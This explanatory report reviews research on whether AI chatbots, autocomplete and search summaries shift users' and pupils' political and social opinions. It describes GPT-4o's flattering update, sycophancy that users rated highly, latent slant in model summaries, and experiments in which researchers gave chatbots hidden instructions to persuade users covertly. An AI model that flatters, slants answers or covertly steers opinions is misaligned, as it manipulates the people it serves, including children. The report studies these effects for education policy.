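AI companies also influence pupils through their teachers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big teachers' unions in the United States, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers over five years. That would put the companies' names in front of about a tenth of the country's teachers, for less than $60 each.

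The union has a good defence for accepting the companies' money. Schools have little money for training, teachers and pupils are already using chatbots, and few people know the tools as well as the companies that make them. Randi Weingarten, the union's president, has said that the union approached the companies first. Teachers lead the training, which covers safety and privacy as well as how to use the products. Without the money, many teachers might well have had no training, or only a company's sales webinar.

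Critics worry more about what such courses will leave out than about false statements. A course can be accurate on every point and still treat AI in the classroom as settled, so that teachers discuss how to use it but never whether to. Nobody has published a good comparison of what teachers do after company-funded and independent training, so this worry hasn't been confirmed, but older sponsored material gives some reason to take it seriously. For *Captive Kids* (1995), the American consumer group Consumers Union reviewed 77 sets of sponsored classroom materials and judged nearly 80% of them biased or incomplete in ways that favoured the sponsor. The group was campaigning against commercialism in schools, so its judgements may have been strict.

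A closer precedent is Be Internet Awesome, Google's internet safety course for children. Seale and Schoenberger (2018) found that it taught children to protect themselves from strangers and scams but taught them little about what companies do with children's data. They also found that it presented Google as impartial and trustworthy. An AI literacy course could have the same gap if it taught pupils to check a chatbot's facts but not to ask how its maker earns money.

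The best-studied commercial programme in American schools is Channel One, a television news service that launched nationally in 1990. It lent schools televisions and a satellite dish, and in return the schools showed most pupils a daily 12-minute broadcast that included two minutes of advertising. At its height, Channel One reached about eight million pupils.

In 1993 Bradley Greenberg and Jeffrey Brand compared pupils in schools with and without Channel One, a classroom news programme that carried advertisements. Viewers knew more about the news it covered. They also thought better of the advertised products and held more materialistic attitudes, but they didn't report buying more of the products. In 2006 Erica Weintraub Austin and colleagues found that pupils remembered more of the ads than of the news stories, and that a media literacy lesson made them more sceptical of advertisers. Both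 studies were small and relied on pupils' own reports. They suggest that commercial messages in class can change what pupils like without much visible effect on what they buy, and that teaching about advertising helps.

A union's training academy compares well with Channel One because a trained teacher can reject a company's advice, while Channel One's ads went straight to children, who had to sit through them. But parents and researchers could watch the same two minutes of advertising as the pupils, whereas they have no recording of a habit that a teacher picked up on a course, such as sending pupils to one particular chatbot.

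### Does fear of losing customers protect pupils?

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid visible bias, because users can leave and governments can cancel contracts. This incentive has worked at times. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of users posting examples of its flattery, and Anthropic promoted Claude as the chatbot without ads in television ads during the 2026 Super Bowl.

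Customers mostly seem to tolerate labelled advertising, however. OpenAI said in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most people on the consultancy's panel would accept ads in return for free access, although they disliked anything that blurred the line between information and promotion. Companies therefore have less reason to do without ads, though they have good reason to keep them separate from information.

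The pressure also corrects only faults that customers notice and dislike. Most people in the book experiment didn't notice the steering. The pressure may even encourage sycophancy, because people enjoy agreement. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. The GPT-4o update failed because its flattery was ridiculous, and a milder version might have kept its users.

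Pupils assigned a chatbot have even less of this protection, because the school or ministry is the customer. Schools signed up for Channel One to get the televisions, and the pupils who watched the ads had no say in the contract. A school that buys a chatbot tutor today sees the price, test scores and perhaps a record of how often pupils log in, but it would have to read some of the answers to find a slant worth complaining about.

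## Do slanted answers change what people think?

Slanted answers can change adults' opinions. The change is usually small after one reading and much larger when a chatbot is used to persuade. But in the best test of everyday use, a chatbot with a hidden slant barely changed anyone's mind in eight weeks. All these experiments tested adults, so any effect on pupils can only be inferred.

### History summaries from ChatGPT and Wikipedia

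*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles homework. In it, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers. The other was a 1968 campaign by university students for courses on the histories and cultures of people of colour.

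Some people read Wikipedia's accounts, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. The summaries were factually accurate and nobody had told the model to take a side, so any slant was latent bias. Readers then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47 and GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57.

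That difference is 0.14 standard deviations (SD). The average would have changed by the same amount if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the rest hadn't moved. If 100 Wikipedia readers were lined up from most conservative to most liberal, a shift of 0.14 SD would take the person in the middle past about six of the others. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That makes it sound bigger than it was, because both averages lie about halfway between those two labels.

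When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries in any group. This is puzzling because there was a shift in the sample as a whole. The difficulty of detecting small effects in smaller groups may fully explain this, but a further analysis found moderate evidence that the summaries had no effect in any of the groups. The overall effect is probably real but close to the smallest that an experiment of this size could detect.

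GPT-4o also produced versions with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant, again without factual errors. Readers of the liberal version averaged 3.67, twice as far from the Wikipedia readers' average as readers of the ordinary summaries were. Opinions shifted among people of all three ideologies. Readers of the conservative version averaged 3.36, but the shift was significant only among people who were already conservative.

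The experiment measures the effect of reading GPT-4o's summaries instead of Wikipedia's accounts, a choice pupils really make. But Wikipedia is not a neutral starting point, and no group read a text known to be neutral. If Wikipedia's accounts of these events lean left, GPT-4o's summaries lean further left than the comparison suggests. If Wikipedia's accounts lean right, GPT-4o's summaries might be neutral.

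The experiment also covered only two events, both protests that the left tends to view with sympathy. The researchers found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning summaries of a wider range of events, including anti-union protests, but they didn't test how those summaries affected readers. They asked for opinions right after the reading, so nobody knows whether the difference lasted until the next day.

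### Writing with biased suggestions

Pupils also use AI while they write. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays in an app that resembled a word processor. Many saw autocomplete suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the model suggested an argument that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

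*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the results. In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. Something about seeing the arguments while writing therefore made them more persuasive.

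In another experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could measure how much it changed. Again, people who saw the model's suggestions moved towards the view the suggestions supported, and people who wrote alone did not.

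Half a point is about five times the difference in the history experiment. But the history experiment used GPT-4o's ordinary summaries, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately made the autocomplete one-sided. Their results show what a company could do with a biased writing tool, but not that any current tool has this effect. The results also cover only the short term.

Few people noticed the influence. Science News reports that about three-quarters of those who saw suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and according to Dolan most people denied that the assistant had affected their thinking. About 30% never accepted a suggestion, yet their opinions shifted too. People chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups. Still, it suggests that pupils may be influenced even if they type every word themselves.

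In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why writers don't notice the assistant's influence. They interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each person's session on screen. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions appeared when a writer paused, typically for two seconds, often before the writer had worked out what to say. Writers then judged the model's idea instead of thinking of their own. Topics the model raised often turned up in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could always delete what they didn't like.

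Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments can't identify the cause of the shift. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. The model's arguments may also be the ones that come to mind most easily afterwards. Some of this can happen without AI. In 1954 the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King reported that students who had to argue for an assigned view tended to move towards it more than students who only listened. A teacher who assigns sides for a debate may therefore shift pupils' opinions a little.

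### AI summaries above search results

AI summaries in search results can change opinions too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed mock search results on four debated health topics to 2,004 people. The results came with a summary that stressed benefits, a summary that stressed harms, or no summary.

People's attitudes moved towards the summary's side by 0.25 standard deviations (SD) when it stressed benefits and by 0.27 SD when it stressed harms. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 SD, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page, where search engines usually put it, moved attitudes more than one in the middle.

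People who know less about a topic seem easier to sway. Xu and colleagues found this for summaries that stressed benefits, but not for those that stressed harms. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result for ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. One-sided AI search answers strongly affected people's views of the system, and a flattering tone had a smaller additional effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had already come across ranked-choice voting. Many pupils get an assignment because they don't know the subject yet, so they would often lack this protection.

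In several of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, people who trusted AI more were easier to influence, but in the voting experiment they were harder to influence. A teacher therefore can't safely assume that the students most sceptical of AI are the least affected.

### What can a chatbot do when it tries to persuade?

In the biggest experiments, researchers explicitly told chatbots to change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

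The models persuaded people mainly with information. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A companion paper in *Nature* tested the same ability during elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. David Rand, a senior author of both papers, warns that even arguments built on accurate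 claims "can still mislead by omission".

A chatbot can change people's views without being more persuasive than a person. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. A chatbot's advantage is that it can hold millions of conversations at once.

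The *Science* and *Nature* experiments measure how well chatbots can persuade people under favourable conditions. The researchers chose the topic, told the model to win the argument and paid people to take part. Leading companies say they want their chatbots to be even-handed, and most users never ask for a debate about a presidential candidate. As Rand also points out, a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it. The results are a good guide to what might happen if a government or an owner turned a popular chatbot into a campaigner, but a poor guide to the effect of ordinary questions, such as asking ChatGPT about inflation.

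### Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden agenda

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions much closer to everyday life. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone version, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting to know the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks.

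Researchers gave some people a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The instructions told it to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and then slip in one or two sentences. The other people got an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

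One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 for eight weeks of covert persuasion. If 100 people were lined up by opinion, the open conversation would move the person in the middle past about 14 others, and the covert campaign would move that person past about one. The open conversation shifted support for paying every adult citizen about $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

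Velez and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The first is that people rarely encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers tried to create more openings from the sixth week by adding an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggesting economic topics to discuss.

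The other reason is that the argument was weak when it did appear. The sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. The covert argument was also easier to ignore than a debate because it came as a remark at the end of an answer about something else, such as household budgets.

Their data support the second reason as well as the first. The researchers estimate that people who did receive the argument moved by only 0.068 SD, less than people who had the open conversation, which suggests that rarity was not the whole problem. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

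People who used the chatbot in the covert campaign rated it slightly more biased than users of the unmodified version rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that campaigned harder would be easier to catch and would lose customers.

Some features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the researchers also made persuasion harder by changing only the system prompt, keeping the instruction mild and telling people at the start that they might encounter persuasive material.

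The experiment also tested a campaign for or against one policy, rather than the latent slant found in audits. A chatbot that leaned the same way on tax, policing and immigration would have many more chances to influence a user, although outsiders would also have more chances to detect the lean. Because the chatbot always argued against the user's view, the experiment can't show how much a slanted chatbot strengthens opinions that people already hold.

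### Is schoolwork more like the laboratory or everyday use?

Homework removes the main obstacle that the covert chatbot faced, because a teacher chooses the subject and 30 pupils may ask a chatbot about it on the same evening. If the subject is contested, such as the causes of a strike, the whole answer will be about it. In this respect, homework is much more like a laboratory experiment than like an adult's everyday use of a chatbot.

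The trial most like a school assignment is one that Velez and colleagues ran before their main experiment. They secretly gave each person one of two chatbots and paid them to discuss social media with it. One chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health and didn't bring up any harms unprompted, while the other covered both sides.

In a survey of 2,922 people that week, those with the one-sided chatbot were 0.17 standard deviations (SD) more favourable to social media. The gap shrank to 0.10 SD three weeks later. About nine weeks after the trial ended, it was 0.03 SD, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered the trial's analysis in advance, so its results deserve a little less confidence than those of the main experiment.

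One change lasted longer, for about eight weeks. Users of the one-sided chatbot remained slightly less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health. This could matter more in a school than the change in opinion, because pupils may have to describe the state of the evidence in an exam.

The table shows whether people in each experiment had to deal with the topic and whether anyone had slanted the text on purpose. These two points matter most for schoolwork.

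| What people did | Did researchers set the topic? | Source of the slant | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read GPT-4o's history summaries instead of Wikipedia's | Yes | The model's ordinary output | 0.14 SD |
| Discussed social media with a one-sided chatbot | Yes | Hidden instruction | 0.17 SD, falling to 0.03 SD |
| Saw an AI summary above or among search results | Yes | One-sided on purpose | 0.25–0.27 SD |
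| Wrote an essay with biased autocomplete | Yes | One-sided on purpose | Nearly half a point on a five-point scale |
| Had one openly persuasive conversation | Yes | Instruction to persuade | 0.36 SD |
| Used a chatbot as they liked for eight weeks | No | Hidden instruction | 0.034 SD |

Schoolwork resembles the first five rows in that somebody else sets the topic. But most leading chatbots have no known instruction to argue for one side of a history question, so the slant a pupil meets is probably closer to that in the first row. A reasonable guess for an adult is that a single assignment on a contested subject shifts opinion by about 0.1 to 0.2 SD, and that the shift fades over some weeks. The 0.36 SD from an open argument is too high for ordinary homework, and 0.034 SD is probably too low.

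Even this guess depends on what the person does with the answer. Somebody who pastes it into a document without reading it can hardly be persuaded by it, while somebody who turns it into an essay may be persuaded more, if the autocomplete results apply to this kind of writing.

A small shift that fades within two months matters little if it comes from one essay. A slant repeated in essay after essay throughout a history course is a more serious concern, but no experiment has tested its effect. Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no sign that covert persuasion built up over time. But their chatbot argued its assigned side in only about 1.2 conversations per person over the eight weeks, so the surveys can't show what 20 slanted assignments would do.

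### Why did warnings work in some experiments and fail in others?

A warning can make a persuasive chatbot much less effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. A chatbot tried to change each person's mind about housing policy or another political topic. Some people first read a short warning that models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%, without significantly reducing people's trust in AI generally. Some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue, but this gave no clear extra protection.

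Warnings about party bias had a smaller effect. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was told to change their minds truthfully. Some people first read a warning that its training text favoured the party they opposed, which made ChatGPT 23% less persuasive. A stronger warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, and made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive.

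A vaguer warning had no measurable effect. It told people that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and to treat these systems as helpful tools. The results table in the preprint *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* shows a difference of 0.017 standard deviations from no warning, well within the margin of error.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people that the autocomplete was biased before they wrote, and told others straight afterwards. Both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who got no warning, and Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

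The wording may partly explain the difference. The warnings that worked gave people a reason to resist, either that somebody might have told the chatbot to manipulate them or that it favoured their political opponents. The vague warning mentioned only that the AI was imperfect. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would fit this explanation. But Naaman says the researchers told people that the AI would be biased, so weak wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

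The setting probably matters more. In a conversation, the user can reply to the chatbot's claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. With autocomplete, the writer has no one to argue with. The suggestion appears inside the writer's own sentence, often before the writer has an opinion to defend, and accepting or rejecting it feels like editing. Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning may have to appear next to each suggestion to help.

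An earlier result, from Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, doesn't fully fit this pattern, because a warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect of the chatbot's sales talk even though people were in a conversation. Perhaps people saw little reason to resist when the worst outcome was a free book they didn't much like. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same warnings on the same political topics with both a chatbot and autocomplete.

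Warnings may also lead people to resist a chatbot when it is right. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was explaining mainstream economics. Among people who had strongly held a mistaken belief, 34% gave it up completely when they saw no warning, but only 22% did so after the stronger warning. Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their notice also makes people less willing to accept accurate corrections. If a teacher tells a class that a chatbot is biased against them, pupils may argue with it more vigorously, but more of them may also keep their mistaken beliefs.

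## Are children and students easier to influence than adults?

Young people are probably somewhat easier to influence than adults, but there is little direct evidence on whether this is true of influence by chatbots. No published experiment seems to have measured under-18s' views on a contested question before and after they asked a chatbot about it. One reason is presumably that researchers would need parents' consent and an ethics board's approval to show them slanted answers.

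Studies of minors have measured things other than influence, such as how much they like a chatbot. *I am here for you* (2025) asked adolescents to read two conversations, one with a chatbot that talked like a caring friend and one with a chatbot that was open about being a machine, and to rate both chatbots for trust, closeness and helpfulness. The friendly style appealed to them, especially to those who were socially or emotionally vulnerable. A teenager who feels close to a chatbot may take its opinions more seriously, but the ratings don't measure this.

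Students are easier to recruit than children, but there is little research on their opinions either. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment on student writing that used a career-planning task. Some participants wrote without AI, some with a neutral assistant and some with a deliberately gender-biased one. The experiment tests whether the bias gets into the text, but a student can write a stereotype without believing it. The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about studies that find no effect. In an earlier one, the assistant's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on.

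### How children decide what to trust

Children are selective about what they believe. From about the age of four, they prefer to learn from people who have been right before, according to research summarised in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*. In a typical experiment, one adult names familiar objects correctly and another gets them wrong. The child then chooses which adult to believe about something new.

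Confidence sways young children too, but a record of mistakes can outweigh it. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with the more confident of two people 59% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the confident person had earlier made mistakes about familiar animals, the figure fell to about 40%.

Those experiments used human speakers. Children respond to machines differently at different ages. In *Shall I Trust You?*, children aged three, five, seven and nine played a trust game with either a person or a robot. Three-year-olds were the most trusting, though at first they trusted the person more readily than the robot. Seven-year-olds generally trusted the robot more. Trust fell over the game's three phases, the last of which gave the partner a chance to restore it.

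Older children also seem to distinguish between kinds of machine. *The Minds That Matter* reports that from about age seven and a half, children preferred to get facts from a robot with a "mind" rather than one with a "heart", and the preference grew stronger with age. When the task was social, they chose the two robots equally often.

A robot in the room is very different from text on a screen, so the exact ages may not apply to chatbots. If the general pattern does, a ten-year-old will trust a chatbot on facts because it seems clever and has usually been right. That is sensible, but it gives little protection against slant. Children learn to distrust a source by catching its mistakes, and a one-sided account of a strike can be free of mistakes. A child who has found a chatbot right about volcanoes, spelling and fractions may also trust its account of the strike.

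Checking a chatbot's answers elsewhere would help, but there is no good national figure for how often young people do this. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,017 American teenagers in April and May 2026 and found that they used AI for schoolwork nearly as often to get direct answers as to brainstorm or have it check their work. *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* (Zimmermann) reports that 63% of those who use AI use it to get answers to their schoolwork. Some may verify the answers afterwards, but a pupil who only wants to finish the assignment has little reason to open a second source.

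### Do political views form in youth?

According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people form their political views in their teens and early twenties and change them much less afterwards. If so, a chatbot's political slant that barely affects a 45-year-old could have a lasting effect on a 16-year-old.

Some of the best evidence comes from American elections. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach (2021), in *The Great Society, Reagan’s Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting*, used 215,693 survey responses to study how the popularity of past presidents affects people's later votes. They gave each year a score, based on how far the president's approval rating was from 50%. A popular Republican or an unpopular Democrat produced a positive score, and the reverse produced a negative one. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, had 71% approval in 1960, so that year scores +21. The model then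 adds up the scores over a voter's life:

lifetime impression = sum, over every age so far, of (weight for that age × score for the year the voter was that age)

The researchers used the survey data to estimate how much events matter at each age. Events mattered most between the ages of 14 and 24, and a generation's preferred party was more or less fixed by 40. White Americans born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, have consistently been 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to support Democratic candidates for president than those born in 1968, who came of age under Carter, Reagan and the first President Bush. The pattern was weaker among minority voters.

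These results concern political events people lived through, not texts they read. Losing a job in a recession at 20 could change someone's politics in a way that reading an essay about a recession would not. The peak also starts at 14, so the study gives no reason to think a nine-year-old's politics are especially easy to shape for life.

Researchers disagree about how firmly views settle in adulthood. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions that the same American adults answered repeatedly between 2006 and 2014. Most changes in their answers didn't last, and lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used longer-running surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values, and found that people keep changing in lasting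 ways throughout life, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people.

People may not become steadily harder to influence as they age. Visser and Krosnick found that people were most open to changing their minds in early adulthood and again in old age. Teenagers are therefore probably more impressionable than their parents, but only by degree. Unsettled views can also change back. For example, a pupil whose opinion of trade unions shifts after one essay may change it again after a summer job.

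### What China's new textbooks changed

China's government set out to change students' politics through their textbooks. Between 2004 and 2010, almost every province introduced new high school politics textbooks. The education ministry wanted schooling to give students "a correct worldview". To measure how well this worked, the economists Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,954 students at Peking University in 2013, of whom 1,335 had studied the new books and 619 the old ones (*Curriculum and Ideology*, 2017).

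The students with the new books were younger and tended to come from different provinces, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead used the differences in when provinces switched. Suppose one province switched in 2008 and its neighbour did not. In the first province, students who started high school in 2007 used the old books and those who started in 2008 used the new ones, while in the neighbour both year groups used the old ones. If trust in officials is 0.3 points higher in the later year group in the first province and 0.1 points higher in the neighbour, the estimated effect of the new books is the difference, 0.2 points.

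This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between provinces and of any change that affected a whole year group nationwide. The researchers applied it to all the provinces at once with an equation that amounts to this:

attitude = province effect + year-group effect + β × new textbook + individual variation

Here "new textbook" is 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for everyone else, and β is the effect of the books. The estimate could still be wrong if something else changed for the same year groups in the same provinces. The researchers checked school spending and changes of provincial leader, and neither made much difference. Attitudes also stayed almost the same across earlier year groups, then changed sharply with the first group to use the new books.

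| Attitude or behaviour | Effect of the new textbooks | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 SD | Yes |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 SD | Yes |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is limited | +0.16 SD | Yes |
| Doubts about ordinary people's political judgement | +0.16 SD | Borderline |
| Scepticism about free markets | +8.7 percentage points | Yes |
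| Avoidance of stocks and bonds | +0.21 SD | Yes |
| Inclusive view of China's ethnic groups | +0.06 SD | No |
| Support for protecting the environment | −0.16 SD | No |
| Political activity, such as voting | +0.08 SD | No |

The government wanted to strengthen the attitudes in the table, including support for the environment, but that support if anything fell. The researchers suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which was also a government priority.

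Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a view among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across all the outcomes was 8%. Earlier research had estimated a rate of 3–8% for the American channel Fox News.

The students' survey answers seem to reflect what they believed. The survey was confidential, its questions did not look like exam questions, and many answers were unflattering to the government. About 65% of students rated their trust in local government at three or lower out of five. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, charities and people in general, so they did not simply make students more trusting. Because the questions were so sensitive, some students may still have repeated what the books taught them without believing it.

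Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates completed the survey. The researchers later gave a paper version to 347 students who hadn't taken part the first time. Their results were very similar to the original ones for trust in officials and views of markets, but quite different for ordinary people's judgement and political activity, so the last two rows are less reliable.

The students had left high school between about ten months and four years before the main survey. By contrast, the one-sided chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested on adults had lost almost all its effect on opinions after nine weeks. Their openly persuasive conversation had a bigger effect than any in the table, but they measured it immediately afterwards, and a smaller change that lasts for years is more important.

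It is hard to say whether other Chinese students would have changed more or less than those at Peking University. The university takes students who did very well at school, so they probably learned the books thoroughly. But they also have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government, which may have made them harder to persuade.

### How a textbook differs from a chatbot

The Chinese textbooks were better placed to influence students than most chatbots are. Students studied them with a teacher for three years. Every province except Shanghai used the same set, so students could not easily find a different version at school. The content also counted towards the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam. A pupil who asks ChatGPT about taxes may read the answer once, get a different one next time and never have to remember either.

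The examination may matter less than it seems, though. Students on the science track took a politics test with much lower stakes, yet the new books changed most of their attitudes about as much as everyone else's. The exception was scepticism about markets, where the effect on science students was not statistically significant.

A textbook's authority can make students wary as well as trusting. Chinese students know that the Communist Party influences what they study, and they could find other views online, but their textbooks still changed their attitudes. Pupils may be less wary of a chatbot, which has no named author and usually answers in a neutral tone.

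A chatbot that a ministry made compulsory would be closer to the Chinese case. If it followed the national curriculum, prepared pupils for their exams and answered their history questions for several years, it would have most of a textbook's advantages, and it could also reply when a pupil objected.

### Reasons to expect small effects

People who have known a pupil for years also influence what the pupil thinks. Ghitza and colleagues cite research from the 1960s which found that party loyalty forms early in life and comes mainly from parents. Friends and teachers influence children too. Even for schoolwork, only a minority of American children say they would ask a chatbot first.

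The adults in the eight-week experiment barely changed their minds, partly because politics seldom came up. Most questions pupils ask probably have little to do with politics either.

Deliberate attempts to change students' politics often fail. China's government did not clearly change students' views on the environment or ethnic identity, even after three years of compulsory lessons. The result for political activity is weaker evidence, because many students had had no chance to vote. In 1968 Kenneth Langton and M. Kent Jennings reported that civics courses had very little effect on the political attitudes of most American high-school pupils. Forty years later, Mack Mariani and Gordon Hewitt compared American colleges and found no sign that left-leaning teaching staff moved students to the left.

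Attempts to influence students can even backfire. After the First World War, some American states banned German from schools to speed up the assimilation of German-Americans. Vasiliki Fouka found that German-Americans who went to school under these bans were more likely to marry other German-Americans and to give their children German names.

These failures are less reassuring for subjects that nobody else discusses with the pupil. Langton and Jennings found larger effects among Black pupils and suggested that more of what the courses taught was new to them. A family that argues about immigration every week may never have mentioned the Seattle General Strike, so a chatbot's account of the strike could be the only one the pupil hears. If chatbots do influence pupils, they probably do so most on unfamiliar history and foreign affairs, and least on the party politics that worries many adults.

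### The same framing in every classroom

A slant too weak to matter in one classroom can matter across a country if every class gets the same one. When teachers cover a strike, one might spend the lesson on the strikers' wages and another on the businesses that had to close, and many of these differences cancel out across thousands of classrooms. If all the pupils ask the same chatbot instead, they all get the same emphasis.

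If a chatbot caused a lasting shift of 0.1 standard deviations on a question that divided pupils evenly, about four in every 100 would end up on the other side. That is about one pupil in a class of 30, which the teacher would have no reason to notice, but 40,000 in a million. A small average shift could therefore matter, although nobody has shown that a chatbot has an effect like this on pupils.

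Some evidence suggests that AI makes students' writing more alike. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 college students to write a short essay with no AI, up to three short AI answers or unlimited AI. The unlimited group's essays were more similar to AI-written text, but no better or worse overall. In that group, 25% would have submitted the essay as their own independent work, compared with 62.5% of those with limited access. In groups of eight, those percentages would be two and five students, so this pilot study can only suggest what a larger one might find.

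Essays can become more similar by staying neutral as well as by taking the same side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays about whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that stayed neutral was about 69% higher among people who relied heavily on AI than among those who had no AI. The writers were not necessarily students, and an AI model sorted the essays by viewpoint. The researchers also found that models sometimes changed an essay's claims when asked only to correct its grammar.

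Teachers often set essays on questions such as whether 16-year-olds should vote so that pupils learn to choose a position and defend it. If a chatbot removes the position from their essays, pupils lose that practice, even though nobody has pushed them to the left or right. A teacher worried about indoctrination might still be relieved to receive 30 balanced essays.

Similar essays are weak evidence of similar beliefs, since a pupil may hand in a neutral essay and still hold a strong opinion. Chatbots also don't always give pupils the same answer, because they tend to adapt to the user's views and their answers vary with the wording of the question. Pupils in many countries already share a textbook, an exam syllabus and Wikipedia, so a chatbot's effect on the variety of their views depends on what it replaces. A pupil who uses one instead of arguing about the question with a teacher or a grandparent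 misses a different point of view, but very little is lost if the pupil would otherwise have copied the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article.

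## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

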